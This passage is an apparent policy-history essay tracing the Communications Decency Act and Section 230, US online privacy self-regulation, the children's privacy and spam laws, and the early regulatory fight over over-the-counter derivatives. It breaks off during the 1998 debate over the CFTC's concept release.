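Senator James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat, had introduced the Communications Decency Act on February 1, 1995, nearly four months before the Prodigy ruling. The Christian Coalition and several anti-pornography groups supported him. Obscene material was already illegal online, but Exon also wanted to keep "indecent" material, which the Constitution protects for adults, away from anyone under 18. He argued that people who sold pornography online should install "electronic bouncers," just as adult bookstores had to turn children away at the door.

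The Senate debated the ban on June 14 as an amendment to a large telecommunications bill. According to the Congressional Record (1995), the maximum penalty was two years in prison and a $100,000 fine, and one senator pointed out that the ban could apply to a "filthy comment" posted to annoy someone. Patrick Leahy of Vermont proposed a quick study by the Justice Department instead. Civil liberties groups, librarians, newspaper editors, advertisers and software companies backed the study, and more than 35,000 people signed an online petition for it.

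The Justice Department also wanted a study. It objected in letters that the ban would cover speech between consenting adults, and that the defenses Exon had written for online services would make it harder to prosecute companies that knowingly profited from obscenity or child pornography. Senator Joseph Biden predicted years of litigation, since the courts had taken ten years to accept a similar law on telephone sex lines. Exon replied that the time for study was over, and entered into the record a letter of support from the University of Nebraska's football coach. The Senate adopted the ban by 84 votes to 16 despite the department's objections.

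Exon agreed with the online services on one point. His co-sponsor, Dan Coats of Indiana, asked him to confirm that companies would not be treated as publishers in libel cases for removing objectionable material, as Prodigy had been, and Exon confirmed it.

On June 30, Representatives Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced their own bill, centered on that point. Its main provisions barred courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and protected a service from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considered objectionable. Cox told the House that he did not want his own children to run into pornography, but that a "Federal Computer Commission" could never keep up with the internet. He argued that parents with filtering software could do better, and that companies would develop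 the software if the law did not punish them for trying. The Orange County Register (1995), Cox's home-county newspaper, praised this approach as far better than "abdicating parental responsibilities to Uncle Sam". A 1995 column for librarians, *Key issues in Congress*, called Cox-Wyden the "carrot" and Exon's ban the "stick".

Opponents of regulation also made the child-protection argument. Cox and Wyden accepted that pornography was a problem for parents and offered a remedy that cost companies nothing.

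The House adopted both approaches on August 4. At 9:10 a.m. it passed a package of amendments that included speech crimes much like Exon's. Less than three hours later it adopted Cox-Wyden by 420 votes to 4, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's alert to its supporters, *House Adopts Exon-Like Speech Crimes, Also Adopts Cox/Wyden Amendment* (1995). Nobody had claimed the ten minutes reserved for opponents. The four members who voted no, Duncan Hunter, Christopher Smith, Mark Souder and Frank Wolf, were all Republicans.

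By this time the public was alarmed, partly because of bad evidence. In late June Senator Charles Grassley had promoted a "remarkable study" by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University on the spread of online pornography, and a *Time* magazine cover story had repeated its findings. Other researchers soon showed that most of the data came from private bulletin boards that charged adults for access, and that the study offered little evidence of what a child would find on the open internet. Congress was therefore responding to a real but exaggerated harm, while online libel had drawn much less attention.

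### One Act, two opposite provisions

Negotiators from the two chambers, including Exon, combined their bills that autumn and winter. Anti-pornography groups now disagreed about how much protection to give internet access providers. Patrick Trueman, a former head of the Justice Department's obscenity section, described the dispute in an article that Representative Robert Dornan had printed in the Congressional Record (Dornan (1996), in *Fighting Pornography on the Internet*). The American Family Association wanted no exemptions. Neither did Henry Hyde, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, who offered a version that made providers liable if they knowingly made pornography available to children. But one large family group and several small ones accepted the exemptions, and Representative Rick White, whose district included Microsoft's headquarters, cited their support when he defeated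 Hyde's version in committee.

Trueman thought that access providers could not have won such concessions from a conservative Congress "without the cover certain pro-family groups gave them". He was not a neutral witness, but his example was a good one. CompuServe had recently blocked more than 200 sexually explicit sites because a German prosecutor thought they were illegal, which suggested that companies could restrict access when they feared the law. Opponents of liability could object that one prosecutor's opinion had been enough to make a company cut off lawful material for customers in other countries.

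Congress passed the Telecommunications Act on February 1, 1996, by 414 to 16 in the House and 91 to 5 in the Senate, and President Clinton signed it a week later. It contained the indecency ban and Section 230. The negotiators said they meant Section 230 to overrule the Prodigy decision. They also added a sentence barring any state or local claim inconsistent with the section, so the immunity preempted state libel law. The immunity did not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law.

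Some later critics describe Section 230 as half of a bargain in which companies received immunity in return for the indecency ban. Above the Law's *Author Of Section 230 Chris Cox Says All The Critics Are Wrong* (2020) summarizes an article in which Cox rejects this account. He is right about the origin, since he and Wyden wrote their bill as an alternative to Exon's. But every member who voted for the final Act voted for both the immunity and the ban, and nobody can know how many would have accepted the immunity alone.

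### The ban falls and the immunity stays

The ACLU and other groups sued on the day Clinton signed the Act. A three-judge court in Philadelphia blocked the indecency provisions in June 1996, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Reno v. ACLU* on June 26, 1997. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the terms "indecent" and "patently offensive" were too vague for a criminal law. Most websites and discussion groups had no affordable way to check a reader's age, so a ban on showing such material to minors would in practice silence speech among adults. Filtering software offered parents a less restrictive alternative. The ban on obscene material survived, and so did Section 230, which nobody had challenged.

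Cannon (1996), in *The Legislative History of Senator Exon's Communications Decency Act*, had argued that the debates showed the ban was unconstitutional and ineffective. Exon answered that the judges had mistaken a temporary limitation for a permanent one. The internet was "infinitely changeable", he wrote, and its designers could build in age checks if the law required them. The courts were probably right about 1996, but Exon's prediction has since gained support. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify their visitors' ages.

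Congress tried again in 1998 with a narrower ban that covered only commercial websites, but the courts blocked it before it took effect. The campaigners had put everything they won into a criminal law about speech, the kind of law American judges examine most strictly, so opponents could undo it with one successful lawsuit.

### Kenneth Zeran's telephone

Section 230 reached a federal appeals court a few months after *Reno*, in a case about an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board. The advertisement was posted on April 25, 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City, and offered "Naughty Oklahoma T-Shirts" with slogans that joked about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" and gave the telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the post. The trial judge, Ellis, called him the victim of a "malicious hoax".

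Zeran got a flood of angry calls, including death threats. He couldn't easily change his number because he ran a business from home. He called AOL, where an employee promised to remove the notice but said the company did not print retractions. The next day a new notice appeared with more slogans, the same number, and advice to call back if the line was busy. More notices followed over the next few days, while Zeran kept complaining to AOL. By April 30 he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. On May 1 an Oklahoma City radio host read the first notice on the air and urged listeners to call. Police watched Zeran's house. The calls fell to about 15 a day only after a newspaper exposed the hoax and the radio station apologized.

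Nobody ever identified the person who posted the notices, and Zeran said AOL's poor records had made that impossible. He sued AOL in 1996, arguing that its duty began when he told the company about the hoax. From then on, he said, it had a distributor's duty to take the notices down promptly, warn its subscribers and watch for repeats. Section 230 barred courts from treating AOL as a "publisher", but it did not mention distributors.

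The appeals court ruled against Zeran on November 12, 1997. In *Zeran v. America Online, Inc.*, Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson (1997) reasoned that libel law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher, so the word "publisher" covered both. He also argued that if a complaint made a service liable, the service would have to investigate every complaint at once and make a legal judgment about each message. Because it could be sued for keeping a message but not for deleting it, it would tend to delete. Anyone who disliked a message could then have it removed by complaining. Services would also have a reason not to look at their own boards, since what they learned could make them liable. The court applied the immunity even though Zeran had sent his notices before the statute was passed.

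FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a lawyer's critique of the decision, calls it wrong on every ground. It also notes the irony that the court found a broad free-speech purpose in a section Congress had designed to encourage the screening of offensive material. The critics have the better argument on the history. To overrule the Prodigy decision, Congress only needed to treat Prodigy as a distributor, as *Cubby* had treated CompuServe. Wilkinson's worry that providers would delete posts whenever someone complained is harder to dismiss. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and nearly every other court followed Wilkinson for the next two decades.

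### What copyright owners had

Copyright owners got almost exactly the rule that Zeran had asked for. In October 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, after the Senate had approved its version 99 to 0. Section 512 of the act protects a service that hosts infringing material only if it names an agent to receive complaints, removes material promptly when a copyright owner sends a proper notice, and closes the accounts of repeat infringers. If the user objects, the service must restore the material within about two weeks unless the copyright owner goes to court.

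Copyright owners' biggest advantage was a strong federal right that Section 230 had left intact. During the debate on Exon's ban in June 1995, Senator Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had made Exon confirm that its liability rules would set no precedent for copyright. The Cox-Wyden amendment had a similar exclusion. Copyright infringement does not depend on knowing that a work is protected, and damages could reach $100,000 for each work. A court had already held a bulletin board operator liable in 1993 for photographs that users uploaded. Online services therefore needed protection from Congress and had to bargain for it. Copyright owners also wanted legislation, including a ban on tools for breaking copy protection. In James Q. Wilson's terms, organized groups on both sides stood to gain or lose, which usually produces a compromise.

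Libel victims had no bargaining power, because Section 230 had already removed the liability that could have made companies negotiate. They were also impossible to organize in advance, because few people expect to become the target of a hoax, whereas a film studio knows that people will copy its films. The indecency campaigners were well organized, but they asked for criminal penalties on speech that was legal for adults, which raised a much larger constitutional problem than a takedown procedure for infringing copies.

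Businesses were also not united behind immunity as a principle. The Business Software Alliance and the Association of American Publishers were both on Leahy's list of groups that preferred a study to Exon's indecency ban, but both represented copyright owners who wanted online services to be liable for infringement.

The bargain depends on the threat of liability, which has recently weakened. Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026) reports that in *Cox v. Sony* the Supreme Court sided with a broadband provider that lower courts had held liable for its customers' file sharing.

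### Speech, growth and people without a remedy

Supporters of Section 230 argue that it let websites publish what ordinary people wrote without hiring lawyers to read it first. Review sites, discussion forums and Wikipedia all depend on that. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, named "freedom from regulation" as a primary reason that computer networks had grown so fast. Silicon Valley lawyers, including several interviewed in the Daily Journal's *As lawyers and lawmakers tackle AI, the 1990s loom large* (2024), still give Section 230 much of the credit. Supporters add that the immunity helps small sites most, since a large company can afford to defend a lawsuit. Doctorow, a longtime critic of the big platforms, makes this case from the left in *Without CDA 230, Facebook will own the internet forever* (2026).

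It is hard to say how much of the growth Section 230 caused. The internet would have grown quickly after 1996 without it. The European Union adopted a rule in 2000 under which a host loses its protection if it knows about illegal material and fails to remove it, and Europeans still have forums and review sites. Europe produced few of the largest platforms, but it differs from the United States in so many other ways that this is weak evidence of Section 230's effect.

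But people like Zeran did what the law normally expects of a victim. They told the company about the harm, and they had no claim when it continued. Matthew Herrick, a New York man, sued the dating app Grindr because a former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick had complained repeatedly, but he too lost under Section 230, in 2019. Victims can sue the person who posted the material, but that is useless when nobody can find the person or the person has no money. Larry Sonsini, a corporate lawyer who advised Google and Netscape in the 1990s, told the Daily Journal that the harms of a permissive approach "were hard to foresee at the time". That is fair for disinformation and the effects on teenagers, but not for anonymous harassment, which Zeran had reported to AOL nine months before the Act passed.

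A duty to remove libelous posts after notice would have been a middle course, and services could have managed it, as they manage copyright notices under section 512. Critics of section 512 say that copyright owners have sent many mistaken notices and that services usually comply to be safe, as Wilkinson predicted. The problem would probably be worse for libel, because a company can often tell whether a song has been copied but seldom whether an accusation is true. Requiring removal only after a judge has found a post libelous would avoid that problem, but court orders are slow, and one would not have stopped Zeran's calls.

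### The law in late 2026

Congress has narrowed the immunity significantly only once. In 2018 it passed FOSTA by 388 to 25 in the House and 97 to 2 in the Senate. The law lets sex-trafficking victims and state prosecutors pursue websites in more cases, and it makes it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution. Unlike libel victims, FOSTA's supporters had organized survivors, a notorious defendant in the classified-advertising site Backpage, and an endorsement from Facebook that split the industry. Federal authorities seized Backpage under older laws days before FOSTA was signed, and prosecutors then rarely used the new crime. Sex workers said that losing the websites where they screened clients had made their work more dangerous.

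Since then the courts have changed the law more than Congress has. Plaintiffs increasingly argue that they were harmed by a platform's design rather than by the messages on it. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. The same month a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the Los Angeles verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms.

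In August the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses an early motion to dismiss must therefore go through evidence-gathering, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories*, a collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt, regard early dismissal as the main value of the law. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects to the ruling on the same grounds for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and warns that small services will suffer as well as large ones. In July another appeals court ruled in the platforms' favor, blocking a Texas law that would have made them monitor and filter content, although Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social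 Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, worries about a dissent that would have weakened Section 230.

Repeal now has support in both parties. In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, with eight co-sponsors, introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act*, which would end Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law. Representative Harriet Hageman's House bill would end it on December 31, 2026, and both bills went to committee, according to California Insider. The Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult entertainment industry, lists the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among the groups promoting the Senate bill. The center, formerly called Morality in Media, campaigned against online pornography in the 1990s.

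The sponsors agree on removing the immunity but not on what should replace it. According to CSIS, most Democrats who want reform want platforms to take down more content, while Republicans want them to take down less. A sunset lets both sides vote for the same bill and postpone that argument for two years. If they failed to settle it, courts would have to decide again whether a service that moderates its users is a publisher or a distributor.

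## Online privacy: self-regulation instead of a statute, 1997 to 2003

The Clinton administration approached privacy much as Cox and Wyden had approached online indecency, by trusting companies and their customers to manage without a regulator. The first principle of its Framework for Global Electronic Commerce, published in July 1997, was that "the private sector should lead". The White House preferred industry privacy codes to legislation but warned that it would reconsider if the codes did not work. It said government might have to act to protect children in particular, since they may not understand what information they are giving away.

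The European Union, by contrast, adopted a directive in 1995 that gave people legal rights over their data and barred companies from sending it to countries without adequate protection. Despite this pressure, the United States did not pass a comparable statute. In 2000 it agreed with the EU on a "safe harbor", under which American companies publicly promised to follow a set of privacy principles and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against any that broke the promise.

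### Counting privacy policies

Both sides argued about four fair information practices, which go back to a 1973 federal study of computer records.

- *Notice:* a website tells visitors what information it collects and what it does with it.
- *Choice:* visitors can refuse uses beyond the one they gave the information for, such as marketing.
- *Access:* visitors can see the information and correct it.
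- *Security:* the website protects the information from unauthorized use.

In 1998 FTC staff visited more than 1,400 commercial websites to see how many followed these practices voluntarily. In a sample of 674 meant to represent all American commercial sites, 92 percent collected personal information, but only 14 percent told visitors anything about what they did with it. About 2 percent posted a full privacy policy.

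The Commission asked Congress for a law to protect children but otherwise gave companies more time to regulate themselves. Companies responded by forming the Online Privacy Alliance, which soon had more than 100 members and published model practices. Seal programs such as TRUSTe let sites display a badge if they followed certain practices and accepted monitoring. In the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), a majority of commissioners again advised Congress to wait, although a survey by Mary Culnan of Georgetown University had just found that only a tenth of heavily visited sites touched on all four practices.

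FTC staff surveyed the web again in February and March 2000, covering a random sample of 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month and, separately, 91 of the 100 busiest sites. This time they also read the privacy policies. According to the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), nearly every site collected personal information, and many policies were hard to follow. Some sites assumed visitors had consented if they did not uncheck a box at the bottom of a form.

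| Share of sites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any privacy statement, random sample | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Any privacy statement, busiest sites | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| All four practices at least in part, random sample | no comparable figure | 10% | 20% |
| All four practices at least in part, busiest sites | no comparable figure | 22% | 42% |

The staff graded generously, giving a site credit for access if it let visitors review, correct or delete a single item, often just an email address. Only 8 percent of the random sample displayed a privacy seal, and the Commission concluded that industry efforts alone were not enough.

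In May 2000 the FTC voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a statute that would require consumer websites to follow all four practices and let an agency write the detailed rules. Without such a law, the FTC could generally punish a site for breaking a privacy promise but could not require it to make one.

Commissioner Orson Swindle called the majority's report "embarrassingly flawed". In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle*, he objected that his colleagues had not estimated what a law would cost and had measured what sites wrote instead of what they did. He thought consumers could avoid sites whose practices they disliked. Commissioner Thomas B. Leary took a middle position in *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, arguing that some legislation was appropriate but that clear notice alone would be enough in most cases.

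Both sides cited figures that were not directly comparable. Opponents of a law cited the jump from 14 to 88 percent, but the 1998 sample represented all commercial sites and the 2000 sample only busy ones. Among the busiest sites, the rise was from 71 to 100 percent, a real but much smaller increase. Swindle pointed out that the doubling from 10 to 20 percent was also misleading, because the 2000 survey used stricter criteria. His closest like-for-like figure for 2000 was 25 percent, which still meant that three-quarters of busy sites failed an easy test.

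### Preemption, lawsuits and three rival bills

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing three days after the FTC released its findings. The printed record, *To Review the Federal Trade Commission's Survey of Privacy Policies* (2003), shows that almost every senator wanted better privacy, but they disagreed about how to get it.

Ernest Hollings, the committee's senior Democrat, had introduced a bill that week with ten co-sponsors. It required companies to get consent before collecting personal information, known as opt-in, and let individuals sue. In return, it would have preempted state internet privacy laws. Wyden, by now a senator, and the Republican Conrad Burns already had a milder bill that built on industry's own programs. John Kerry, a Democrat, thought Congress was moving too fast, and asked why it should restrict websites when a shop could record everything a customer bought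 with a card. That summer Kerry joined the committee's chairman, John McCain, in a third bill, which required companies to notify people and let them opt out.

Privacy advocates disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. Jason Catlett, whose company Junkbusters helped people stop junk mail and telemarketing, praised Hollings's bill for including a right to sue but wanted states to remain free to experiment. Jerry Berman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned of a "crazy quilt" of state laws, with some 270 bills pending. Both wanted a federal statute. The senators were more seriously divided, because some doubted that it was time for one.

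Industry was much more united. America Online and the Online Privacy Alliance both opposed broad rules. The Alliance's witness, Christine Varney, a former FTC commissioner, noted that the FTC's own website would have failed the agency's test. When McCain asked whether she could understand Yahoo's eight-page privacy policy, she replied that this was not a fair test. Hollings complained that many of the same companies had demanded federal protection for their copyrights three years earlier, and that nobody then seemed to think the technology was changing too quickly for a statute.

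Reformers also made an economic argument that depended on the boom. The FTC argued that a law would help online commerce, citing one estimate that privacy fears had cost up to $2.8 billion in sales in 1999, and Hollings and Burns made similar arguments. But online sales were growing very fast without a law, and when growth slowed in 2001, opponents could argue that a weakened industry should not bear new costs. Reformers also had no single disaster to point to. Wyden wanted to act before an "Exxon Valdez of privacy", a disaster like the 1989 oil spill, but Congress adjourned without passing any of the bills.

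### A new chairman and the attacks of September 11

President George W. Bush appointed Timothy Muris to replace Robert Pitofsky, the chairman who had backed the 2000 request. The other four commissioners stayed, so the change ended the 3-to-2 majority. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* on October 4, 2001, Muris (2001) said that the country needed "more law enforcement, not more laws", at least for the time being.

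Muris gave several reasons. A 1999 banking law had made financial companies mail their customers large numbers of privacy notices, which few people could understand. A 40-member FTC advisory committee had failed to agree on what access and security should mean. An online privacy law would not cover the larger amount of data that companies collected offline, and nobody had good figures on what the law would cost. He proposed instead to increase the FTC's privacy resources by half, prosecute companies that broke their privacy promises, and create a national list of people who did not want telemarketing calls. Some privacy advocates liked the plan, according to ClickZ's *Privacy Advocates Pleased by New FTC Agenda*.

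The change of chairman explains the speech better than the attacks of September 11, which came just over three weeks before it. Muris had spent four months preparing the agenda, mostly before the attacks, and described national security as outside the FTC's business. His objections were also close to those Swindle had made in 2000.

The attacks probably had more effect in Congress, which passed the Patriot Act that October, giving investigators wider access to communications and business records. Even so, in May 2002 the Commerce Committee, which Hollings now chaired, approved a revised version of his bill by 15 votes to 8. The bill would have required opt-in consent for sensitive information and an opt-out for the rest, allowed limited private lawsuits and preempted state law. It never reached the Senate floor.

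### Why children got a law

In June 1998 the FTC reported that 89 percent of the 212 children's sites it surveyed collected personal information, usually without involving parents. Senators Richard Bryan and McCain introduced a bill in July, and the FTC (1998) testified in support of it in September. In October, four months after the report, Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act as part of a large budget bill.

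The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act covers children under 13. Websites aimed at them, and other sites that know a user is that young, must explain what they collect, get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting it, and let parents review it. The FTC writes the detailed rules and enforces them along with state attorneys general, and industry groups can submit their own guidelines for approval. Families cannot sue under the act, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. The act broadly resembles the law that the FTC requested in 2000 for users of all ages.

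The main difference was that nobody could argue that children should protect themselves by choosing better websites. Kerry and the companies resisted opt-in for adults, but it was uncontroversial when a parent was the one opting in. The FTC cited a poll in which 72 percent of parents objected to sites asking for a child's name and address, even for internal use. But a general law was popular too. In one poll, 82 percent of online households agreed, strongly or somewhat, that government should regulate how companies used personal data. The children's law therefore probably passed less because of public opinion than because there was no respectable argument against it.

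The children's privacy bill was also cheaper for business. Most companies had few customers under 13, and America Online, which already required parental consent in its children's area, supported it. The bill did not allow private lawsuits, so companies had one less reason to oppose it. Sympathy for children would not have been enough without these features. The second indecency ban, which was in the same budget bill, failed in court.

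Passing the children's act hurt the wider campaign. At the 2000 hearing, both Varney and America Online's witness listed it among the laws that they said made a general one unnecessary. The act also gave companies a reason to turn children away. Swindle cited press reports that some small sites had stopped serving children, and a lawyer's estimate that compliance would cost each of her clients $60,000 to $100,000 a year. Children could often get around an age limit by lying about their birthdays.

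The original Senate bill also gave some protection to teenagers up to 15, according to ProPublica's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998*. In March 2026 the Senate passed a bill without objection to extend the act to teenagers, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

### Spam and the federal ceiling

Burns and Wyden's privacy bill had failed, but they had more success with unsolicited email. By 2003 more than 30 states had spam laws, and California had just passed one of the strictest. Starting January 1, 2004, that law would have banned commercial email to Californians who had not agreed to receive it and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message.

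President Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, two weeks before California's law requiring consent for commercial email was due to take effect. The federal act lets companies send unsolicited email as long as they include a postal address, stop when a recipient asks and do not deceive. It gives ordinary recipients no right to sue. It also overrides state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except for rules against falsehood and deception. California's consent requirement therefore never took effect, and no other state could require companies to get permission first.

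There was a reasonable argument for one national rule. An email address does not show where its owner lives, so the strictest state could in practice have set the rule for the country. But Congress could have replaced the patchwork of state laws with California's standard, and it chose a weaker one. California's law would have done little about criminal spammers, who ignored the federal law as well, but legitimate marketers obey the law and would have had to ask permission before emailing people.

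That year's campaign against unwanted phone calls went much better for consumers. The FTC opened the national do-not-call list that Muris had proposed, and people registered tens of millions of numbers within months. When a federal judge ruled in September that the agency lacked the authority to run the list, Congress voted within two days to grant it, by 412 to 8 in the House and 95 to 0 in the Senate. Like website visitors, the people who benefited had been scattered and unorganized, but registration made them a constituency whose size every member of Congress could see.

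### Would a statute have helped?

Muris's doubts about notices have held up. Nearly every company now posts a privacy policy and few people read one, so a law that mainly required notice and choice might have achieved little. Companies also avoided the cost of complying with detailed rules while their business was still changing rapidly. The FTC has used its existing powers effectively, as in 2019, when it fined Facebook $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy settlement.

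The FTC could act against Facebook because the company was already under an order. A system that punishes broken promises makes a clear privacy policy riskier than a vague one. The Prodigy ruling had created a similar problem for services that moderated their users. Binding standards for access and security would have reduced the incentive to write vague privacy policies, because companies could not have escaped the standards by promising less. But experts found these requirements the hardest to define in 2000, so Congress would have had to trust an agency to work them out, which Swindle and Varney opposed.

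As of late 2026, the United States has no general federal privacy statute. States have filled part of the gap, beginning with California in 2018. A Republican bill that the House debated in June would replace 22 state laws with one national standard, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Hawaii's consumer protection office opposes the bill because it would stop states from passing stronger laws, Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reports.

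## Over-the-counter derivatives: from a request for comments to a statutory exemption, 1992 to 2010

The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for a privacy law in 2000 and did not get one. Two years earlier, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the small agency that oversees futures markets, had only published a list of questions about over-the-counter derivatives, financial contracts it already had some power to regulate. Within six months Congress barred the agency from acting on the answers, and in December 2000 it removed most of these contracts from the agency's authority.

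### A swap in numbers

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or an interest rate. Futures and some other derivatives trade on public exchanges. An over-the-counter derivative is one that two parties arrange privately, and the most common kind is the interest-rate swap.

Suppose a company owes $10 million at a floating interest rate, now 6 percent, and worries that rates will rise. It makes a five-year swap with a bank. Each year the company will pay the bank a fixed 6 percent of $10 million, and the bank will pay the company the floating rate on the same sum. In practice, whichever side owes more pays the difference.

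| Floating rate | Interest on the loan | Payment under the swap | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500,000 | Company pays bank $100,000 | $600,000 |
| 6% | $600,000 | None | $600,000 |
| 7% | $700,000 | Bank pays company $100,000 | $600,000 |

The $10 million, known as the notional amount, never changes hands. Suppose that rates rise to 7 percent after a year and everyone expects them to stay there. The bank then owes the company $100,000 a year for four more years, which has a present value of about $340,000. If the bank failed, the company would lose that amount, only 3.4 percent of the notional amount.

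The same gap exists in the market as a whole. In mid-1997 the main types of swap had a notional value of $28.7 trillion, the number people usually quote when they want to alarm the public about derivatives. The CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) applied an estimate from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, and put the swaps' market value at about 3 percent of notional value, or $860 billion.

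These contracts had an uncertain legal status because of a law that Congress passed in 1974, before they existed. The law gave the CFTC exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over contracts "in the character of" futures, and required them to trade on CFTC-regulated exchanges. Banks began offering swaps in the 1980s, outside any exchange. *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (Jickling 2003) explains that swaps do the same economic job as futures, so a court could have ruled that they were illegal off-exchange futures and therefore unenforceable. Anyone losing money on a swap had a reason to seek that ruling.

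### The 1993 exemption and the losses of 1994

Congress dealt with part of the problem in 1992 by letting the CFTC exempt swaps from most of the Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that governs futures. The agency granted the exemption in January 1993, on four main conditions. Only institutions, businesses and very wealthy people could take part. The contracts could not be standardized enough to be interchangeable. Each party had to take the other's creditworthiness into account, which ruled out a clearing house (a body that stands between buyer and seller and guarantees both sides). Nobody could trade the swaps on anything like an exchange. The CFTC kept its power to punish fraud and manipulation.

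Congress had still not decided whether swaps were futures. The exemption also could not cover swaps tied to a single company's share price. A 1982 agreement between regulators, which Congress had written into law, banned futures of that kind, and the CFTC could not waive the ban.

In 1994 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, and several large users of derivatives lost heavily. Procter & Gamble took a charge of about $157 million on two swaps it had bought from Bankers Trust. The larger swap had a notional amount of $200 million, but its formula magnified changes in interest rates many times, so the 3 percent rule did not apply to it. Gibson Greetings, a card company, lost about $20 million with the same bank. In December the CFTC issued a fraud order against a Bankers Trust affiliate over its sale of swaps. That month Orange County, California, filed for bankruptcy after losing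 $1.5 billion, according to *Unregulated Derivatives Trading*, a critical account by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Merrill Lynch later paid the county $400 million to settle claims over its part in the losses.

Orange County's losses were a weaker argument for regulating swaps than reformers claimed. The county's treasurer had borrowed heavily to buy bonds and complex notes, and much of the loss came from ordinary borrowing. The CFTC acknowledged that some of the well-known losses of the 1990s involved instruments its statute did not cover.

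GAO had warned in May 1994 that a few dealers dominated the market, and that the sudden failure of one could endanger the others, including federally insured banks. It recommended federal supervision of all major dealers, because affiliates of securities firms and insurers were subject to little. Henry Gonzalez and Jim Leach, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House Banking Committee, sponsored one such bill, and Representative Edward Markey sponsored another. Neither became law. The commission that Congress later set up to investigate the 2008 crisis blamed the bills' failure on lobbying by dealers and the opposition of Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve.

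Dealers offered voluntary standards instead. In March 1995 six large investment firms, calling themselves the Derivatives Policy Group, published a framework for managing risk and dealing with customers. They agreed to send the CFTC quarterly reports on their 20 largest exposures, without naming the customers, which gave regulators information they had not had before. The framework described most transactions as "arm's-length", meaning that each side had to look after itself. But about half of the derivatives users GAO surveyed for a 1997 report thought their dealer owed them some special duty of care in at least some transactions. GAO also counted 360 substantial losses by users, 58 percent of which involved complaints about how the dealer had sold the product.

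### What Brooksley Born asked

Brooksley Born, a Washington lawyer, became chair of the CFTC in 1996 and began reviewing its rules. By 1998 many swaps had become standardized, and several organizations were designing clearing houses for them, although the 1993 exemption did not cover cleared swaps. Born therefore proposed a concept release, a document in which an agency asks for comments before drafting a rule.

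Born raised the idea in April 1998 at a meeting of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which brings together the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC. An unidentified person took handwritten notes, which may not record anyone's exact words. The Clinton Presidential Library released the notes years later, and the Project On Government Oversight, the watchdog group that found them, published extracts in *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*.

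According to the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, who had spent most of his career at Goldman Sachs, said the financial community was "petrified" and the plan would create uncertainty over trillions of dollars of transactions. If Born went ahead, the Treasury would announce that the CFTC had no jurisdiction. Greenspan worried that once regulators started changing the rules, they could not undo what they had started. SEC chairman Arthur Levitt thought it would be "problematic" to act without the other agencies. Rubin also said he did not disagree with the substance of what the CFTC was doing and only wanted a "better way to proceed". Born thought Rubin was asking the agency not to uphold the law.

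The CFTC issued the release on May 7. It contained at least 70 numbered questions. Some pointed toward more regulation:

- Should dealers register with the agency, hold a minimum amount of capital, or keep records?
- Should they have to warn customers about risks and report regularly on what a customer's position was worth?

Other questions pointed toward less regulation. The CFTC asked whether to widen the exemption to standardized swaps, whether to allow clearing houses and electronic trading, and whether the industry could handle some of these matters through self-regulation. It promised to apply any new restriction only to future contracts and to defer to other regulators where they already had adequate standards. It also said that every existing exemption remained in force.

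That same day Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt issued a joint statement, which the Treasury Department (1998) distributed. They had "grave concerns" about the release, questioned the CFTC's jurisdiction, and offered to pursue legislation. Greenspan also said that day that the market had grown up in a period of unusual prosperity and that nobody would know how vulnerable it was until something tested it, a remark that would have supported Born's case.

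### Was the alarm justified?

Dealers had some reason to worry. In February the CFTC had commented on an SEC proposal on derivatives dealers, warning the SEC that some of the contracts might fall under the CFTC's exclusive authority. If that meant they were futures, swaps on individual shares might have been illegal all along. Only non-standardized contracts were exempt, so a regulator's question about whether a contract was standardized could sound like a threat. Opponents also warned that the business could move overseas.

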